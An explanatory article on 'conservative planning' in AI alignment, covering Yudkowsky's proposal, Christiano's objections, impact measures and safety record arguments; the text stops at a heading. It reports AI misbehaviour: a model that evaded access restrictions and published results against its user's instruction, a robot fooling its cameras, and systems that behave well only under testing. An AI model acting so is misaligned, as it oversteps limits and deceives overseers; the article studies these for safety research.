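# Conservative planning: preferring plans that resemble approved ones

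## The proposal and the problem it answers

Conservative planning is a proposal in AI alignment, the field that studies how to build AI systems that do what people intend. Under this proposal, a system that makes plans should, other things equal, prefer plans that resemble approved or customary ones. If asked for a burrito, it should buy the ingredients and cook them rather than invent a new way of manufacturing burritos. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed the idea in 2016 on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles.

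### Plans, objectives and optimisers

A plan is a series of steps that a system could carry out, together with the results it predicts from them. An objective is a rule that gives each plan a score, usually based on those predicted results. An optimiser is a system that searches possible plans for one that scores highly on its objective. For example, a car's route finder is a simple optimiser whose plans are routes and whose objective gives higher scores to routes with shorter travel times.

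Let P be the set of plans open to the system, U(p) the score of plan p, and V(p) how good the plan really is for the people it affects. A pure optimiser returns the plan in P with the highest U(p). Nobody can write V down in full, so designers supply a U that agrees with V on the cases they thought of. That may do well enough while P holds only ordinary plans. When the system gets more knowledge or better tools, P grows. The highest U in P can't fall, because every old plan is still available, but the chosen plan may have a lower V than before. It may be a kind of plan that no designer had in mind, and U and V can disagree badly on such plans.

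Listing the harms one by one does not solve the problem. Yudkowsky gives the example of poison in Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary*. A designer teaching a system what counts as a good burrito might include one laced with botulinum toxin and label it bad. The system may then avoid botulinum but still accept ricin. If the designer adds a ricin burrito to the examples, the system may still accept one containing radioactive iodine-131. The designer has to foresee every poison, and a search through enough recipes can find one that the designer missed.

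A small case of the same kind occurred in a robotics laboratory. In a comment under Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a robot that the researcher Chelsea Finn had told him about. As he remembered it, the robot's task was to put a block into a slot. Her team demonstrated the task, trained the robot to recognise success, and then trained it to bring about whatever it would recognise as success. The robot held the block where it looked to the cameras as if it were in the slot, though it was far away. Christiano thought the team had solved the problem by adding information about the position of the robot's joints, and he granted that the episode does not show the full difficulty. The misplaced block did no harm, and the people in the room could see that it was misplaced.

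### An AI with limited tasks

Yudkowsky made his proposal for task-directed AGI, which Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes. An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that can do roughly the whole range of intellectual work that people do. A task-directed AGI follows a series of orders from its users, each limited enough in scope that the system can carry it out with bounded effort and resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such a system a genie, in contrast to a sovereign, which pursues long-term goals in the world on its own.

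A genie might be easier to make safe for several reasons. The user can answer questions before and during the task, if the system notices ambiguities. The system needs only enough power for its tasks, and each task ends. Describing one safe way to do one valuable job may also be simpler than describing everything that people value. Arbital describes the hoped-for gain as, at most, a step from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". It also describes a drawback, which is the moral hazard that arises because whoever gives the orders has a powerful tool available for as long as the system runs.

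The standard example is an order to paint all the cars on Earth pink and do nothing else. Yudkowsky (2016) described ways an optimiser could get this wrong. If more pink cars always score higher, the best plan fills the reachable universe with tiny pink cars. If the score depends on certainty that no car was missed, the system may paint everything in the world in case some of it counts as a car. It could use white paint under pink light because white is cheaper than pink, or poisonous paint if that is cheaper too. It could build nanomachines (molecule-scale machines) that paint the cars and then keep copying themselves, or a second AI that finishes the cars and then carries on into space. Yudkowsky concluded that, among other requirements, the system should ask the user before developing any new technology for the job.

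Conservative planning is easy to confuse with two other entries in the list of research problems that follows. An impact measure penalises a plan for how much it changes the world, and mild optimisation has the system stop searching once it finds a plan that does the job well enough. Conservative planning concerns the kind of steps in the plan. A plan could have a small impact and come from a search that stopped early, yet still rely on a machine that nobody has ever built.

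Christiano doubted that the user's orders and checks added as much safety as Yudkowsky supposed, and proposed a variant of the genie to show why. Where the original would consult a person, the variant usually predicts what the person would say and acts on that, consulting them only occasionally. Christiano claimed that this variant fails catastrophically only if it predicts wrongly or if the original genie would have failed too. It also requires much less human labour, since a true genie needs a person for every medium-term or long-term decision. The reply on Arbital was that predicting people well is the hard part. A cautious genie could perhaps make a burrito safely without being able to predict what humanity would think, in the long run, of machines that make burritos. Much of the motive for conservative planning is that it is supposed to work for a system with only a poor grasp of human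 values, whereas Christiano's variant needs a fairly good one, at least in the cases that matter. Neither side had experimental evidence.

### The burrito, the box and the stars

Yudkowsky explained the preference through three examples. The first is about making a burrito, and Christiano (2016) quoted an early version of it in a comment on 19 March 2016. The task is to make a real burrito that is safe to eat. One plan is to buy ingredients from a shop and cook them. Another is to build nanomachinery that assembles the burrito. If the two plans do equally well on everything else, a conservative planner cooks. Yudkowsky called the cooking plan conservative because burritos usually come about that way and because the plan has more in common with the elements of plans that people have already approved. He thought it less likely to produce a poisonous burrito. The preference is not absolute.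 In his shorter statement of the idea, the system cooks only if the nanotechnology "wasn't especially necessary to accomplish the goal".

The second example takes place inside a computer game. The AI watches human players run around, then takes control of a character that can fly and has to move a box to the end of a room. A conservative plan keeps the character on the ground because the players stayed on the ground. This restriction comes entirely from the examples, since nobody has told the AI that flying is bad. Flying is probably harmless in this room, so the example shows the preference separately from any concern about danger. It also shows a drawback, because if flying would have been quicker, the preference slows the character down for no benefit that anyone can name in advance.

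Yudkowsky's third example returns to the pink cars and gives the reason for accepting that drawback. Suppose the designers have built in an impact measure to keep the painting job within bounds, but the measure has a loophole. The AI finds a plan that turns all matter within reach into pink-painted cars, and the plan is acceptable by the faulty measure. To carry it out, the AI would have to do things like "disassemble stars to make more cars and paint". No one has ever taken a star apart, and no approved plan contains anything like it, so a system that prefers conservative steps would be unlikely to take this one automatically.

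The impact measure scores a plan's effects on the world, while the conservative preference looks at the means. A mistake in one need not be a mistake in the other, so a plan that gets past the impact measure may still contain a step that stands out as strange. Arbital is explicit that the purpose is not to cripple the AI's abilities. The system may be capable of taking stars apart or building the nanomachines, but it does not have permission to do so by default.

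Yudkowsky wrote only that such steps are "likely" to be non-conservative. The qualification matters because whether dismantling a star counts as unfamiliar depends on how the system compares steps. If the step is described as "obtain raw materials from a nearby source", it sounds like something factories do every day. His examples all rely on a human reader's sense of what is ordinary, and he gave no formula to replace it.

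### Two versions of the proposal

What should happen when the unfamiliar plan is the better one? In the burrito case, synthesis by nanomachine might have less impact and fewer side effects than any plan that involves a kitchen. Yudkowsky separated two problems here that lead to rather different systems.

Suppose a plan has several steps, and some test classifies each as familiar or unfamiliar. Let k(p) be the number of unfamiliar steps in plan p.

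- In one version, the system tries to produce a plan with few or no unfamiliar steps. It looks for a small k(p), ideally zero, among the plans that would accomplish the task.
- In the other version, the system may produce any plan. It then flags the k(p) unfamiliar steps and reports them to the user, who checks them before the system acts.

With the restrictive version, a person need not look at every plan, because the preference has already shaped the search. But the results are worse. The system chooses a mediocre plan with no odd steps over a good plan with one, and for some tasks it may find no plan at all. The flagging version keeps the good plan as an option, but the user has to understand the odd step well enough to judge it. Arbital notes that this brings in "the standard problems with user checking".

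A system could combine the two by looking first for a plan made of familiar steps and turning to the user only when every such plan was clearly worse. Yudkowsky described the nanomachine case in roughly this way. Either way, the system needs a test to tell familiar steps from unfamiliar ones. A lenient test lets the stars through in both versions, while a very strict one leaves the restrictive system unable to act and makes the other report every trivial novelty to the user.

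### The ordinary banana

Yudkowsky returned to the idea in a 2022 work of fiction, which he announced in *Let’s See You Write That Corrigibility Tag* (2022). There he challenged readers to write a better list of safety principles than the one he was about to publish. Corrigibility is the property of a system that lets its makers correct it or switch it off. The principles were for a "Bounded Thing", a machine that carries out a single task or class of tasks without destroying the world, so the setting is much the same as in 2016. *Jan Kulveit's corrigibility thoughts distilled* (2023) summarises the story: an invented civilisation has plans for a limited AI that it would build only in an emergency, with every safeguard it could think of.

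The list later appeared on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, under the title *Corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan*. Dath ilan is the name of the invented world. One of the list's principles is conservatism. If an ordinary banana will solve the problem, the machine should use one rather than genetically engineer a banana for the purpose.

The line is serious despite its fictional frame. Yudkowsky said in his announcement that he had already written up some of the principles more seriously, and the banana example is recognisably a reworking of the burrito one. The idea has changed in two ways, however. In 2016 the preference applied to plans for action in the world, but in 2022 it also covers the machine's own thinking. At every level of a problem, down to the small subtasks of its reasoning, the machine should settle on an unsurprising solution, though not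 the least surprising one. The standard of comparison has also changed. In 2016 a plan could count as conservative because it resembled either approved plans or the way things usually happen. The banana qualifies because bananas of its kind are common, not because anyone has approved it.

### One component among others

On Arbital, Yudkowsky called conservative planning a possible "component among others" rather than a solution to alignment. He illustrated its limits with the old, unsuccessful idea of aligning an AI by training it on smiling faces as examples of what it should bring about. An optimiser with that goal might cover everything within reach in microscopic smiley faces. Yudkowsky imagined adding his two remedies. A conservative concept would narrow what counts as a smile to those on actual people who feel pleasure, and conservative planning would limit the system to producing those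 smiles in ways that resemble how smiles already come about.

The resulting system would give people heroin, which already exists, rather than invent a new drug, and would produce more people through pregnancy rather than grow living heads by nanotechnology. Yudkowsky claimed only that this outcome is significantly closer to what the designers wanted than the microscopic faces are. Every step is familiar, but the objective is still wrong. He also warned that if safety depends heavily on this preference, a powerful search will put optimization pressure on the definition of "conservative", as it does on everything else, and some plan that fits the definition may still be dangerous.

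## Familiar goals, familiar means and approved means

Yudkowsky's two remedies for the smiling-face AI are both forms of conservatism. A conservative concept restricts the AI's goal, while conservative planning restricts its means. The AI can be limited to familiar means or to approved means, and these differ because a method can be common without anyone having approved it.

### The conservative concept

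A conservative concept is a simple rule that covers the known positive examples and as little else as possible. Arbital gives the example of someone who has a category of numbers in mind and says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to it, while 4, 14 and 28 do not. At least four rules fit all seven answers.

| Rule | Numbers it admits |
|---|---|
| Odd numbers | Infinitely many, including −1 and 9^999 |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 9 |
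| Prime numbers from 3 to 19 | 7 |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 |

A learner that looks for the simplest rule settles on "odd numbers" and so accepts 9^999, which has little in common with 3 or 19 apart from being odd. The last rule is the narrowest, but it is only a list and admits nothing new. Yudkowsky's conservative candidates are the two in the middle. Of these, the rule about primes is slightly more complicated and leaves out 9 and 15. The seven answers don't settle whether 9 belongs, so a learner that excludes it may be wrong.

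A formula can express the trade-off. Among the rules that fit the examples, the learner picks the rule C with the lowest K(C) + λS(C), where K(C) is the rule's complexity, S(C) is the number of things it admits, and λ sets how much narrowness matters. At λ = 0 it picks "odd numbers", and at a very high λ it picks the bare list. The definition on Arbital includes both simplicity and narrowness but does not fix λ, and counting the possible burritos a rule admits is much harder than counting numbers.

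One commenter on Arbital thought an ordinary classifier might work if its training penalized false positives a hundred times as heavily as false negatives and also penalized complexity. But in the number example, all four rules classify the seven numbers correctly, so only the complexity penalty separates them, and the classifier still chooses "odd numbers". As another comment there points out, the examples may be ambiguous in ways the designers don't know about, and then the learner lacks the information to work out what they meant. Its safest course is to stay very close to the positive examples.

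For physical goals, the rule has to describe the objects themselves, not the system's images of them, because two burritos can produce identical images even if one is poisonous.

### The 2016 research agenda

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) lists conservative concepts among its eight research topics. Its example is a system that should make a fairly average screwdriver after seeing scans of 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects. If the system uses the simplest possible concept of a screwdriver, it may make extremely tiny ones because those are cheaper to make. If the concept is as narrow as possible, the system may report that it can't make any, because it can't copy one of the 10,000 as precisely as it was scanned.

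The tiny screwdriver is an example of a general pattern that the computer scientist Stuart Russell had described. When an objective depends on only some of the variables that a system controls, the system will often push the others to extreme values, and people may care about one of those. The simplest rule for a screwdriver leaves out size, so the system can choose whatever size saves the most.

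Taylor and colleagues considered the obvious methods and found a fault in each. A system could train a classifier and build whatever the classifier accepts with the highest confidence, but that search tends to find odd objects that the classifier gets wrong. Adding these objects to the training data helps only partly, because new ones turn up and people may find them hard to label. Another method trains one network to make objects and a second to tell them apart from real examples. This standard may be too strict, since a system can often detect a difference it can't remove. For instance, it might not have the exact shades of paint used on the original screwdrivers.

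They suggested identifying the examples' important features and making new objects that match on those features, with a separate check for anomalies. They also suggested admitting only objects that count as screwdrivers under every plausible reading of the data. But they were not sure that "conservative concept" names one well-defined thing rather than a loose set of intuitions about caution.

The clearest example of the hoped-for benefit is in *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a 2016 talk on the agenda from Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A system with a conservative concept of a sandwich might wrongly reject some good sandwiches, but it would not make the riskier mistake of accepting a toxic one.

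### Ordinary goals and ordinary means

Conservative planning is not one of the agenda's eight topics, although the agenda opens with an example where it is needed. People ask a system to find a cure for Parkinson's disease. They might approve of a plan to rent computers and search widely through possible remedies, but disapprove of a plan to multiply robotic laboratories that would do great damage to the biosphere. Both plans could end in the same cure, so a narrow concept of "cure" gives no reason to choose between them.

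The burrito shows how the two restrictions cross.

| | Ordinary means | Extraordinary means |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary burrito** | A cook buys ingredients and makes a burrito like the examples | Nanomachines assemble a burrito like the examples |
| **Strange burrito** | A cook rolls a burrito the size of a grain of rice | Nanomachines assemble a burrito too small to see |

A conservative concept excludes the bottom row, while conservative planning counts against the right-hand column. A system with only the conservative concept could build the nanomachines, and anything else they did would not count against the burrito. If the system had only the planning preference, it could serve the grain of rice.

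The boundary between the two depends on what information the learner may use. Every burrito among the examples came out of a kitchen, so "cooked by a person" is a simple rule that fits them all and narrows the concept. If the learner may use an object's history, a burrito made by a nanomachine no longer counts as a burrito, and the concept excludes some plans that the planner would otherwise have to exclude. The concept would still not exclude steps that play no part in making the burrito, such as switching off the smoke alarm before frying.

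### Christiano's alternative

Christiano (2016) doubted that designers needed to build in conservatism at all. He proposed that the system keep a probability distribution over what "burrito" might mean and make the thing most likely to be a burrito, rather than the most burrito-like thing possible.

The numbers show why this is attractive. Suppose a learner gives the four rules above, from widest to narrowest, the weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, which are invented for illustration. The probability that a number belongs is the total weight of the rules that admit it:

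- 21 scores 0.4, since only "odd numbers" admits it.
- 9 scores 0.7.
- 7 scores 0.9.
- 3, 5, 13 and 19 each score 1.

A system that selects the likeliest member will choose a known member or something close to one. It has no penalty on size, and its caution comes entirely from its uncertainty about which rule is right.

In reply to Christiano, Yudkowsky imagined a learner trained on fresh burritos labelled as good and stale ones labelled as bad. The burrito it rates most probable might have no trace of staleness, or might lie far beyond any of the examples on the dimension that separates fresh from stale. A hypothesis that burritos can be too fresh would restrain the learner, but Yudkowsky saw no guarantee that it would have one. He also imagined that a learner that models how people recognise burritos might produce a weird object whose appearance makes people absolutely certain they are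 looking at a burrito.

An experiment by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, which MIRI cited, gives his worry some support. An image classifier recognised a panda with 57% confidence. After the researchers changed the picture very slightly, the classifier labelled it a gibbon with 99% confidence. High confidence is therefore poor evidence that an input is normal. However, Christiano's proposal relies on many competing hypotheses, and this result comes from a single trained classifier.

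Yudkowsky granted that a learner with enough imagination might turn out conservative without anyone designing it to be. But he suspected that for systems not far above human ability, it could be easier to build the caution in directly.

Three days later, Christiano (2016) divided the problem into two cases. In the first, designers show the system some burritos and hope that it extends the concept as they intended. He felt hopeless about this case. In the second, some process that people can actually run decides what a burrito is, given enough time, and the only worry is that the system makes mistakes. He thought the learner could become cautious in this case without a special rule. If "definitely a burrito" is easy to learn, a learner that makes only definite burritos earns a high reward, so training should produce that behavior.

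Yudkowsky found the second case puzzling. He asked whether it assumed a judge that the system could not seize and that would catch poisons unknown to its makers. He thought it would be much simpler to extend a concept cautiously from examples than to define such a judge. Christiano answered that this depended on how strong the judge must be. He agreed that an extremely powerful judge would be hard to build, but thought it more likely that one modestly stronger than the burrito maker would be enough. Such a judge could, for example, check 1% of the burritos, using fifty times the resources the maker used on each. Checking would then take half as many resources as making all the burritos.

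Extra resources alone may not be enough. Taylor and colleagues credit Christiano with observing that some bad acts are easier to commit than to detect. For example, a system that writes novels might plagiarise one, and a cleverer reader could still miss it. Christiano regarded finding a strategy that lets the judge win as the biggest open problem for his approach.

They also differed over method. Christiano wanted to turn such problems into learning problems first and see which proved hard, because hand-written rules have a poor record against systems that learn. The reply on Arbital was that researchers might find out too late. A toy system could seem to have learned the concept perfectly because its tests resembled its training, and nobody would have tested the assumption that matters for a much more capable system.

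Christiano's argument is stronger where a reliable judge exists, because training would then supply most of what a rule of narrowness would add. Without such a judge, the learner has only its examples and hypotheses, and it could still produce Yudkowsky's burrito that is too fresh. Judging a plan is harder than judging a burrito, because the judge must assess how each step affects the rest of the world as well as the finished burrito.

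### Familiar and approved

Whether a planner compares its plans with approved ones or with past events hardly matters for making burritos, since cooking is both common and acceptable. It matters a great deal for actions that are familiar but not approved, such as burglary, which appears thousands of times in the training data of a system trained on news reports and crime novels.

Let k(p) be the number of unfamiliar steps in a plan, and n(p) the number of steps that no responsible person has approved for the purpose. Suppose someone asks a system to fetch a document from an office that is locked until Monday, and one plan is to break a window. Breaking a window is familiar but unapproved, so k = 0 and n = 1. If a hospital committee approves the first trial of a new operation, the operation is unfamiliar but approved, so k = 1 and n = 0. A system that considered only familiarity would accept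 the break-in and resist the operation.

Unlike familiarity, approval is also specific to a purpose. A householder who lets a builder cut through one wall to fit a door has not approved of cutting through walls in general. So a planner that relies on approval has to record what each approval was for.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model taking a familiar step that its user had ruled out. OpenAI was testing an internal model, built to work alone for long periods, on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a significant improvement. Its instructions were to post the results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. But the contest's instructions tell participants to submit results through a pull request, a public proposal to change the shared code on the website GitHub, and the model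 opened one.

Programmers open pull requests every day, and participants in this contest normally submit results that way, so the final step easily passes a test of familiarity. It fails a test of approval because the person in charge of the task had limited the results to Slack. The contest's organisers had approved pull requests from participants in general, though, so it matters whose approval counts. The earlier steps were less ordinary, because the model had to get around restrictions that blocked outside access, and a good test of familiarity might have caught it there. Nobody was testing conservative planning, so the incident cannot show how well either standard would have worked. OpenAI closed the request quickly, but other participants had already seen the method, and six later record submissions cite it.

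There is plenty of evidence of what is familiar, but it mixes good conduct with bad. Approvals reflect somebody's judgement, but they are few, and most harmless steps, such as opening a fridge, have never been formally approved. A planner that insisted on explicit approval could do very little, so it has to extend approval to similar steps, which requires some measure of how far apart two plans are.

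### Impact measures and whitelists

Arbital's *Low impact* describes one version of an impact measure, which penalizes each possible policy in proportion to the expected distance between its predicted outcome and the outcome if the system does nothing. The hope is that "big effect" will be easier to define than "bad effect", because what counts as bad depends on people's values at every point.

If a system hires builders to make a home for a homeless family and the family moves in, a conservative planner has no reason to reject the plan, because every step is customary. An impact measure, however, penalizes the large change in the family's life. Taylor and colleagues point out that such a system could lower its penalty by building the house and then preventing anyone from entering it. A conservative planner would have a reason not to do that, since builders don't normally do it. It would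 also have a reason not to use a nanomachine to make one burrito, because the method is unusual, even if the machine left no other trace and so received a low impact penalty.

However, a planner that sticks to the usual procedure could do worse than one that tries to limit its effects. Arbital considers whether a low-impact system could accept the consequences that most ways of doing a task would have. Most ways of painting cars pink lead people to notice pink cars, and few release self-replicating machines. But someone who orders the shutdown of a nuclear plant wants as little radioactivity released as possible, even if most ways of shutting it down would release more.

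In *Worrying about the Vase* (2018), the alignment researcher Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, proposed an impact measure that borrows from conservative planning. The system learns a list of permitted changes to objects from examples of acceptable behaviour. It also keeps a probability for what each object is. If its actions shift those probabilities in a way that is not on the list, it receives a penalty in proportion to the shift. In one example, the system must find the shortest path of blue tiles and has a can of blue paint. Turning red tiles blue is not on the list, so the system is penalised if it paints its own path.

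TurnTrout compared this system with an ordinary learning system in 100 small, randomly generated grid worlds. Both earned a reward for reaching a goal square quickly, with no explicit penalty for breaking things. The ordinary system broke more than 80 vases. The system with the list finished every level without breaking any, as long as its simulated sensors were not too noisy. The grids were at most five squares by five and contained only simple objects, so the result is limited evidence about a system that makes plans in a city.

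Turner's list covers only what happens to objects. His scheme doesn't penalize passing a powerful magnet over a hard drive, because the drive is still a drive after its data are erased. A conservative planner would check approved office plans and find none that use magnets. If someone else is about to break a vase, Turner's system has a reason to stop them, since it is penalized for the broken vase whoever breaks it. He called this clinginess and thought it a serious flaw. A preference about the steps in the system's own plan doesn't give it this reason to intervene. Turner believed that the list would help with near-term systems but doubted that it would keep working as systems became much more capable.

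### Stopping early and copying people

Arbital's *Mild optimization* illustrates mild optimisation with a system that is told to paint one car pink, paints it and stops, without trying to improve the twentieth decimal place of its score. Mild optimisation differs from low impact, because a system that minimises its impact as far as it can is still optimising very hard.

Taylor and colleagues describe how accepting the first plan that is good enough can fail when the order is to make at least 1,234,567 paper clips with a 99.9% chance of success. The first plan the system considers might be to make as many paper clips as is physically possible, and that plan may well pass the threshold, so the system carries it out. A conservative planner would reject that plan, because factories fill orders without turning everything in reach into paper clips. But a conservative planner might compare ten thousand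 ordinary recipes to find the very best burrito, which is not mild optimisation even though all the methods are familiar.

Of these approaches, imitation is the most similar to conservative planning. Taylor and colleagues discuss a system whose goal is to do what a trusted person would have done after some time to think. MIRI presented this as a way to use an AI's abilities while having it stick mostly to fairly normal strategies, which is close to the aim of conservative planning. In a comment on Arbital, Christiano asked whether the only advantage of conservatism over imitating human burrito-making was that it might be easier to achieve. It might be easier because imitating a person at complex work may require a detailed model of that person's psychology, and building the model could be harder than doing the work.

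Imitation and conservative planning give different answers when the person being imitated would do something new. Taylor and colleagues give the example of an engineer designing a new type of jet engine. A faithful imitator would design one too, whereas a conservative planner would prefer an existing design if it served the purpose, or would flag the new parts for a person to check. An imitator might also use means far stranger than the behaviour it copies. For example, a system trying to predict a trusted person's choice might perform surgery on that person's brain. A conservative planner would reject the surgery, even if the resulting plan were ordinary.

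## The case for expecting less harm from familiar plans

Yudkowsky preferred the cooked burrito because it seemed less likely to be poisonous. He didn't spell out why, but an argument with four premises would support him, and it applies to plans of any kind:

1. Approved plans did little serious harm when people carried them out.
2. Plans that resemble them share whatever made them harmless.
3. The harmful plans that an optimiser would otherwise choose are mostly unlike approved ones.
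4. Conditions have not changed in ways that matter.

If all four are true, a system that prefers plans resembling approved ones should do less serious harm than one that takes whichever plan scores highest. But it can still do harm. Home cooks sometimes give their guests food poisoning, and a system that cooks as they do will sometimes do the same.

### What a clean record proves

The usual evidence for the first premise is that people have carried out a plan many times without serious harm. Such a record limits how high the risk can plausibly be. Suppose each run independently has the same probability p of causing serious harm. The probability of n runs in a row without serious harm is then (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability is 5%, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so the bound is about 3/n.

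Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons for series of more than 30 patients. Some surgeons were claiming no deaths in their series of keyhole operations.

| Runs without harm | Upper bound on the risk per run | Harms to expect in 10,000 more runs at that risk |
|---|---|---|
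| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

After 300 clean runs, the risk could still be 1%. That may be acceptable if the worst outcome is a stomach ache, but not if the plan could contaminate a city's water. Counting all approved plans together would give a longer record, but the bound would then apply to their average risk, and one of them might be far more dangerous than the rest.

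The rule also assumes that somebody would notice the harm. Motorists used leaded petrol from 1922 until July 2021, when service stations in Algeria stopped selling it. As early as 1924, dozens of workers at a Standard Oil refinery went to hospital and five died after convulsions, according to Arab News' *Leaded petrol runs out of gas, century after first warnings*. Yet almost all petrol sold worldwide still contained lead until the 1970s. The UN Environment Programme's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021) estimated that ending its use would prevent more than 1.2 million premature deaths and save $2.45 trillion a year.

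A conservative planner asked to fuel a fleet of lorries in 1960 would have bought leaded petrol. A motorist who had filled the tank with it 300 times would have reported no problems, because the harm fell mostly on other people, years later, and was hard to trace to any one journey. More journeys would not have helped, because every tank contained the same hidden hazard, so the journeys were not independent trials of the petrol's safety.

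A defender of the proposal can reply that the planner would have done no worse than the people around it, who were buying the same fuel. That is fair as long as the planner acts on roughly the same scale as people do. But the proposal also depends heavily on people to find out what is wrong with their own customs, which in this case took most of a century.

Arbital gives heroin as an example of a conservative way to produce smiles. This is a different sort of counterexample, because heroin's harms are well known. Heroin is familiar, but no responsible person has approved it for that purpose, so the example does not refute a premise about approved plans. The same premise about merely familiar plans would be false, because people's ordinary behaviour includes a great deal of serious harm. The argument therefore supports a planner that relies on approval more than one that relies on familiarity.

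The second premise extends the record from approved plans to plans that resemble them, and whether it holds depends on the measure of resemblance.

### Three failures of search

Yudkowsky expected three kinds of failure from powerful optimisers and hoped that conservatism would reduce them. These failures are the main reason to believe the third premise, that the harmful plans are mostly strange.

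Arbital's *Edge instantiation* describes the tendency of the best-scoring plan to be an extreme case. For example, Bill Hibbard's smiling-face AI would make microscopic faces. With M kilograms of matter and m kilograms per face, it can make M/m faces. Its score rises as m falls, so the best plan uses the smallest object that still counts as a smiling face. A random choice among all the things that count as smiling faces might well be an ordinary one, but a search for the highest score always picks an extreme one.

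Arbital's other example is an order to fill a cauldron, by which the user means four buckets of water. Each attempt to correct the objective leaves an extreme plan available:

- If the score rises with the amount of water, the system floods the workplace.
- If the designer forbids it to move more than 50 kilograms, it builds helper machines that move the rest.
- If any amount from four buckets up scores 1 and anything less scores 0, the system can still raise its chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99% by building machines that keep refilling the cauldron.
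- If it may stop at any plan that scores well enough, the flood still qualifies, as the vast paper-clip plan did. Some stage of the search might then prefer the flood for an unrelated reason, such as using less disk space.

Yudkowsky's claim that such corrections will keep failing is a hypothesis about advanced systems. If he is right, a conservative planner has an advantage, because it doesn't need a separate correction for each extreme. People fill cauldrons with buckets and then stop, and they don't build machines that build more machines. A simple flood is harder to rule out, because it could consist of nothing but pouring buckets, and a test that checked each step separately might miss it.

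An unforeseen maximum occurs when designers choose an objective because the best plan they can think of is a good one, but the system finds a higher-scoring plan that they never considered. *Unforeseen maximum* gives the example of a 2009 talk in which the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that an AI should maximize how much its compression of sensory data improves over time. He thought this would lead it to do science and make art, since both reveal patterns that allow a shorter description of the world. Yudkowsky suggested that the AI could more easily build a device that encrypts long, regular streams of 1s and 0s. Each encrypted stream would look random until the device revealed the key, and would then compress to almost nothing. The device could then start again with a new key.

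People may miss such plans because they look for plans they would like. Schmidhuber was thinking of valuable activities that improve compression, and the encrypting device is not one. Forbidding bad plans one at a time has the same problem as listing poisons. *Unforeseen maximum* contrasts that method with drawing a boundary around approved plans, so that designers don't have to list what lies outside it.

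A context disaster occurs when a system behaves well in testing but badly later, after new options have opened up. A system built to maximise smiles may at first have no better method than making people happy, so its tests go well. Once it can build with molecules, it can score higher on the same objective by making tiny smiling faces. Designers might foresee this danger and still be unable to test for it, which is one way it differs from an unforeseen maximum. Arbital suggests that a sufficiently conservative optimiser might keep using options like the approved ones even as many new kinds of plan became available.

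Familiar plans offer less protection if a system behaves well only because it is being tested. It might imitate a conservative planner until nobody can correct it, in which case its record of ordinary plans would be weak evidence of what it would do next.

These examples are thought experiments about systems much more powerful than their designers. A more modest, real example is the robot that held a block where it only looked correctly placed. Every demonstration had ended with the block in the slot, so a planner that compared whole movements with the demonstrations might have rejected that movement.

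The third premise is weaker for a system with few options beyond those people already have, because the harmful plans open to it are often ordinary ones. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a customer-service agent that has come to associate refunds with good ratings, and so offers refunds, which are routine for shops, when nobody has requested them. As a system becomes more capable, strange plans make up a larger share of what it could do, and the premise becomes more plausible. But the system also has more chances to find a harmful plan that passes for a familiar one.

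### A second barrier behind the impact measure

In Yudkowsky's pink-car example, the impact measure has a loophole, and the familiarity of the steps acts as a second barrier. This barrier adds less protection the more often it fails on the same plans as the impact measure.

Suppose the impact measure lets through one harmful plan in 100, and so does the familiarity test. If their failures are independent, only one harmful plan in 10,000 gets past both. If they fail on exactly the same plans, the second test adds nothing, and one in 100 still gets through.

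There is some reason to expect the two tests to fail independently, because an impact measure examines a plan's effects and conservative planning examines its means. Arbital also notes that some strange, extreme plans have only small effects. Even a flawless impact measure would allow those plans, but a preference for familiar steps might rule them out. Both tests, however, rely on the system's own picture of the world. If the system wrongly believes that a building is empty, it may treat demolishing it as a routine job and predict no deaths.

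An optimiser also picks plans by their scores, not at random. If its search covers a million harmful plans, about 100 will pass both tests even if only one in 10,000 does. The optimiser can choose any of these that scores higher than the good plans.

### An old procedure on a new rocket

The fourth premise, that conditions have not changed in ways that matter, can fail even when a plan is identical to one that worked. On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off its path about 40 seconds into its flight sequence, broke up and exploded at about 3,700 metres, according to the European Space Agency's statement *Ariane 501* (1996). The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board (1996) described the flight control system as "of a standard design". Its inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement, came from Ariane 4.

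According to BTW Media's summary of the Board's findings, the system's alignment routine kept running after lift-off, when Ariane 5 no longer needed it. The engineers had kept the Ariane 4 timing so that the two rockets would have more in common. During the flight, the routine tried to convert a number into a 16-bit format, which holds only whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767, and the number was outside that range. The error shut down the unit. An identical second unit failed in the same way, and the two failures were about one data cycle apart.

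The system's specification did not include Ariane 5's trajectory, and the tests had simulated the units' outputs instead of using the real units. Tim Furniss reported that the corrective measures could cost up to $320 million.

A planner that compared only the steps would have rated the alignment routine as perfectly familiar. To catch the problem, it would also have had to compare the conditions and notice that the routine had never run on a rocket with this trajectory. The identical units also show that a second barrier gives no protection against a fault it shares with the first.

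The first recommendation in ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* was to switch off the alignment routine immediately after lift-off and, more generally, to run no software in flight unless the flight needs it. This is almost the reverse of conservative planning, because engineers must justify each old step they keep rather than each new step they add.

### AI agents that repeat what worked

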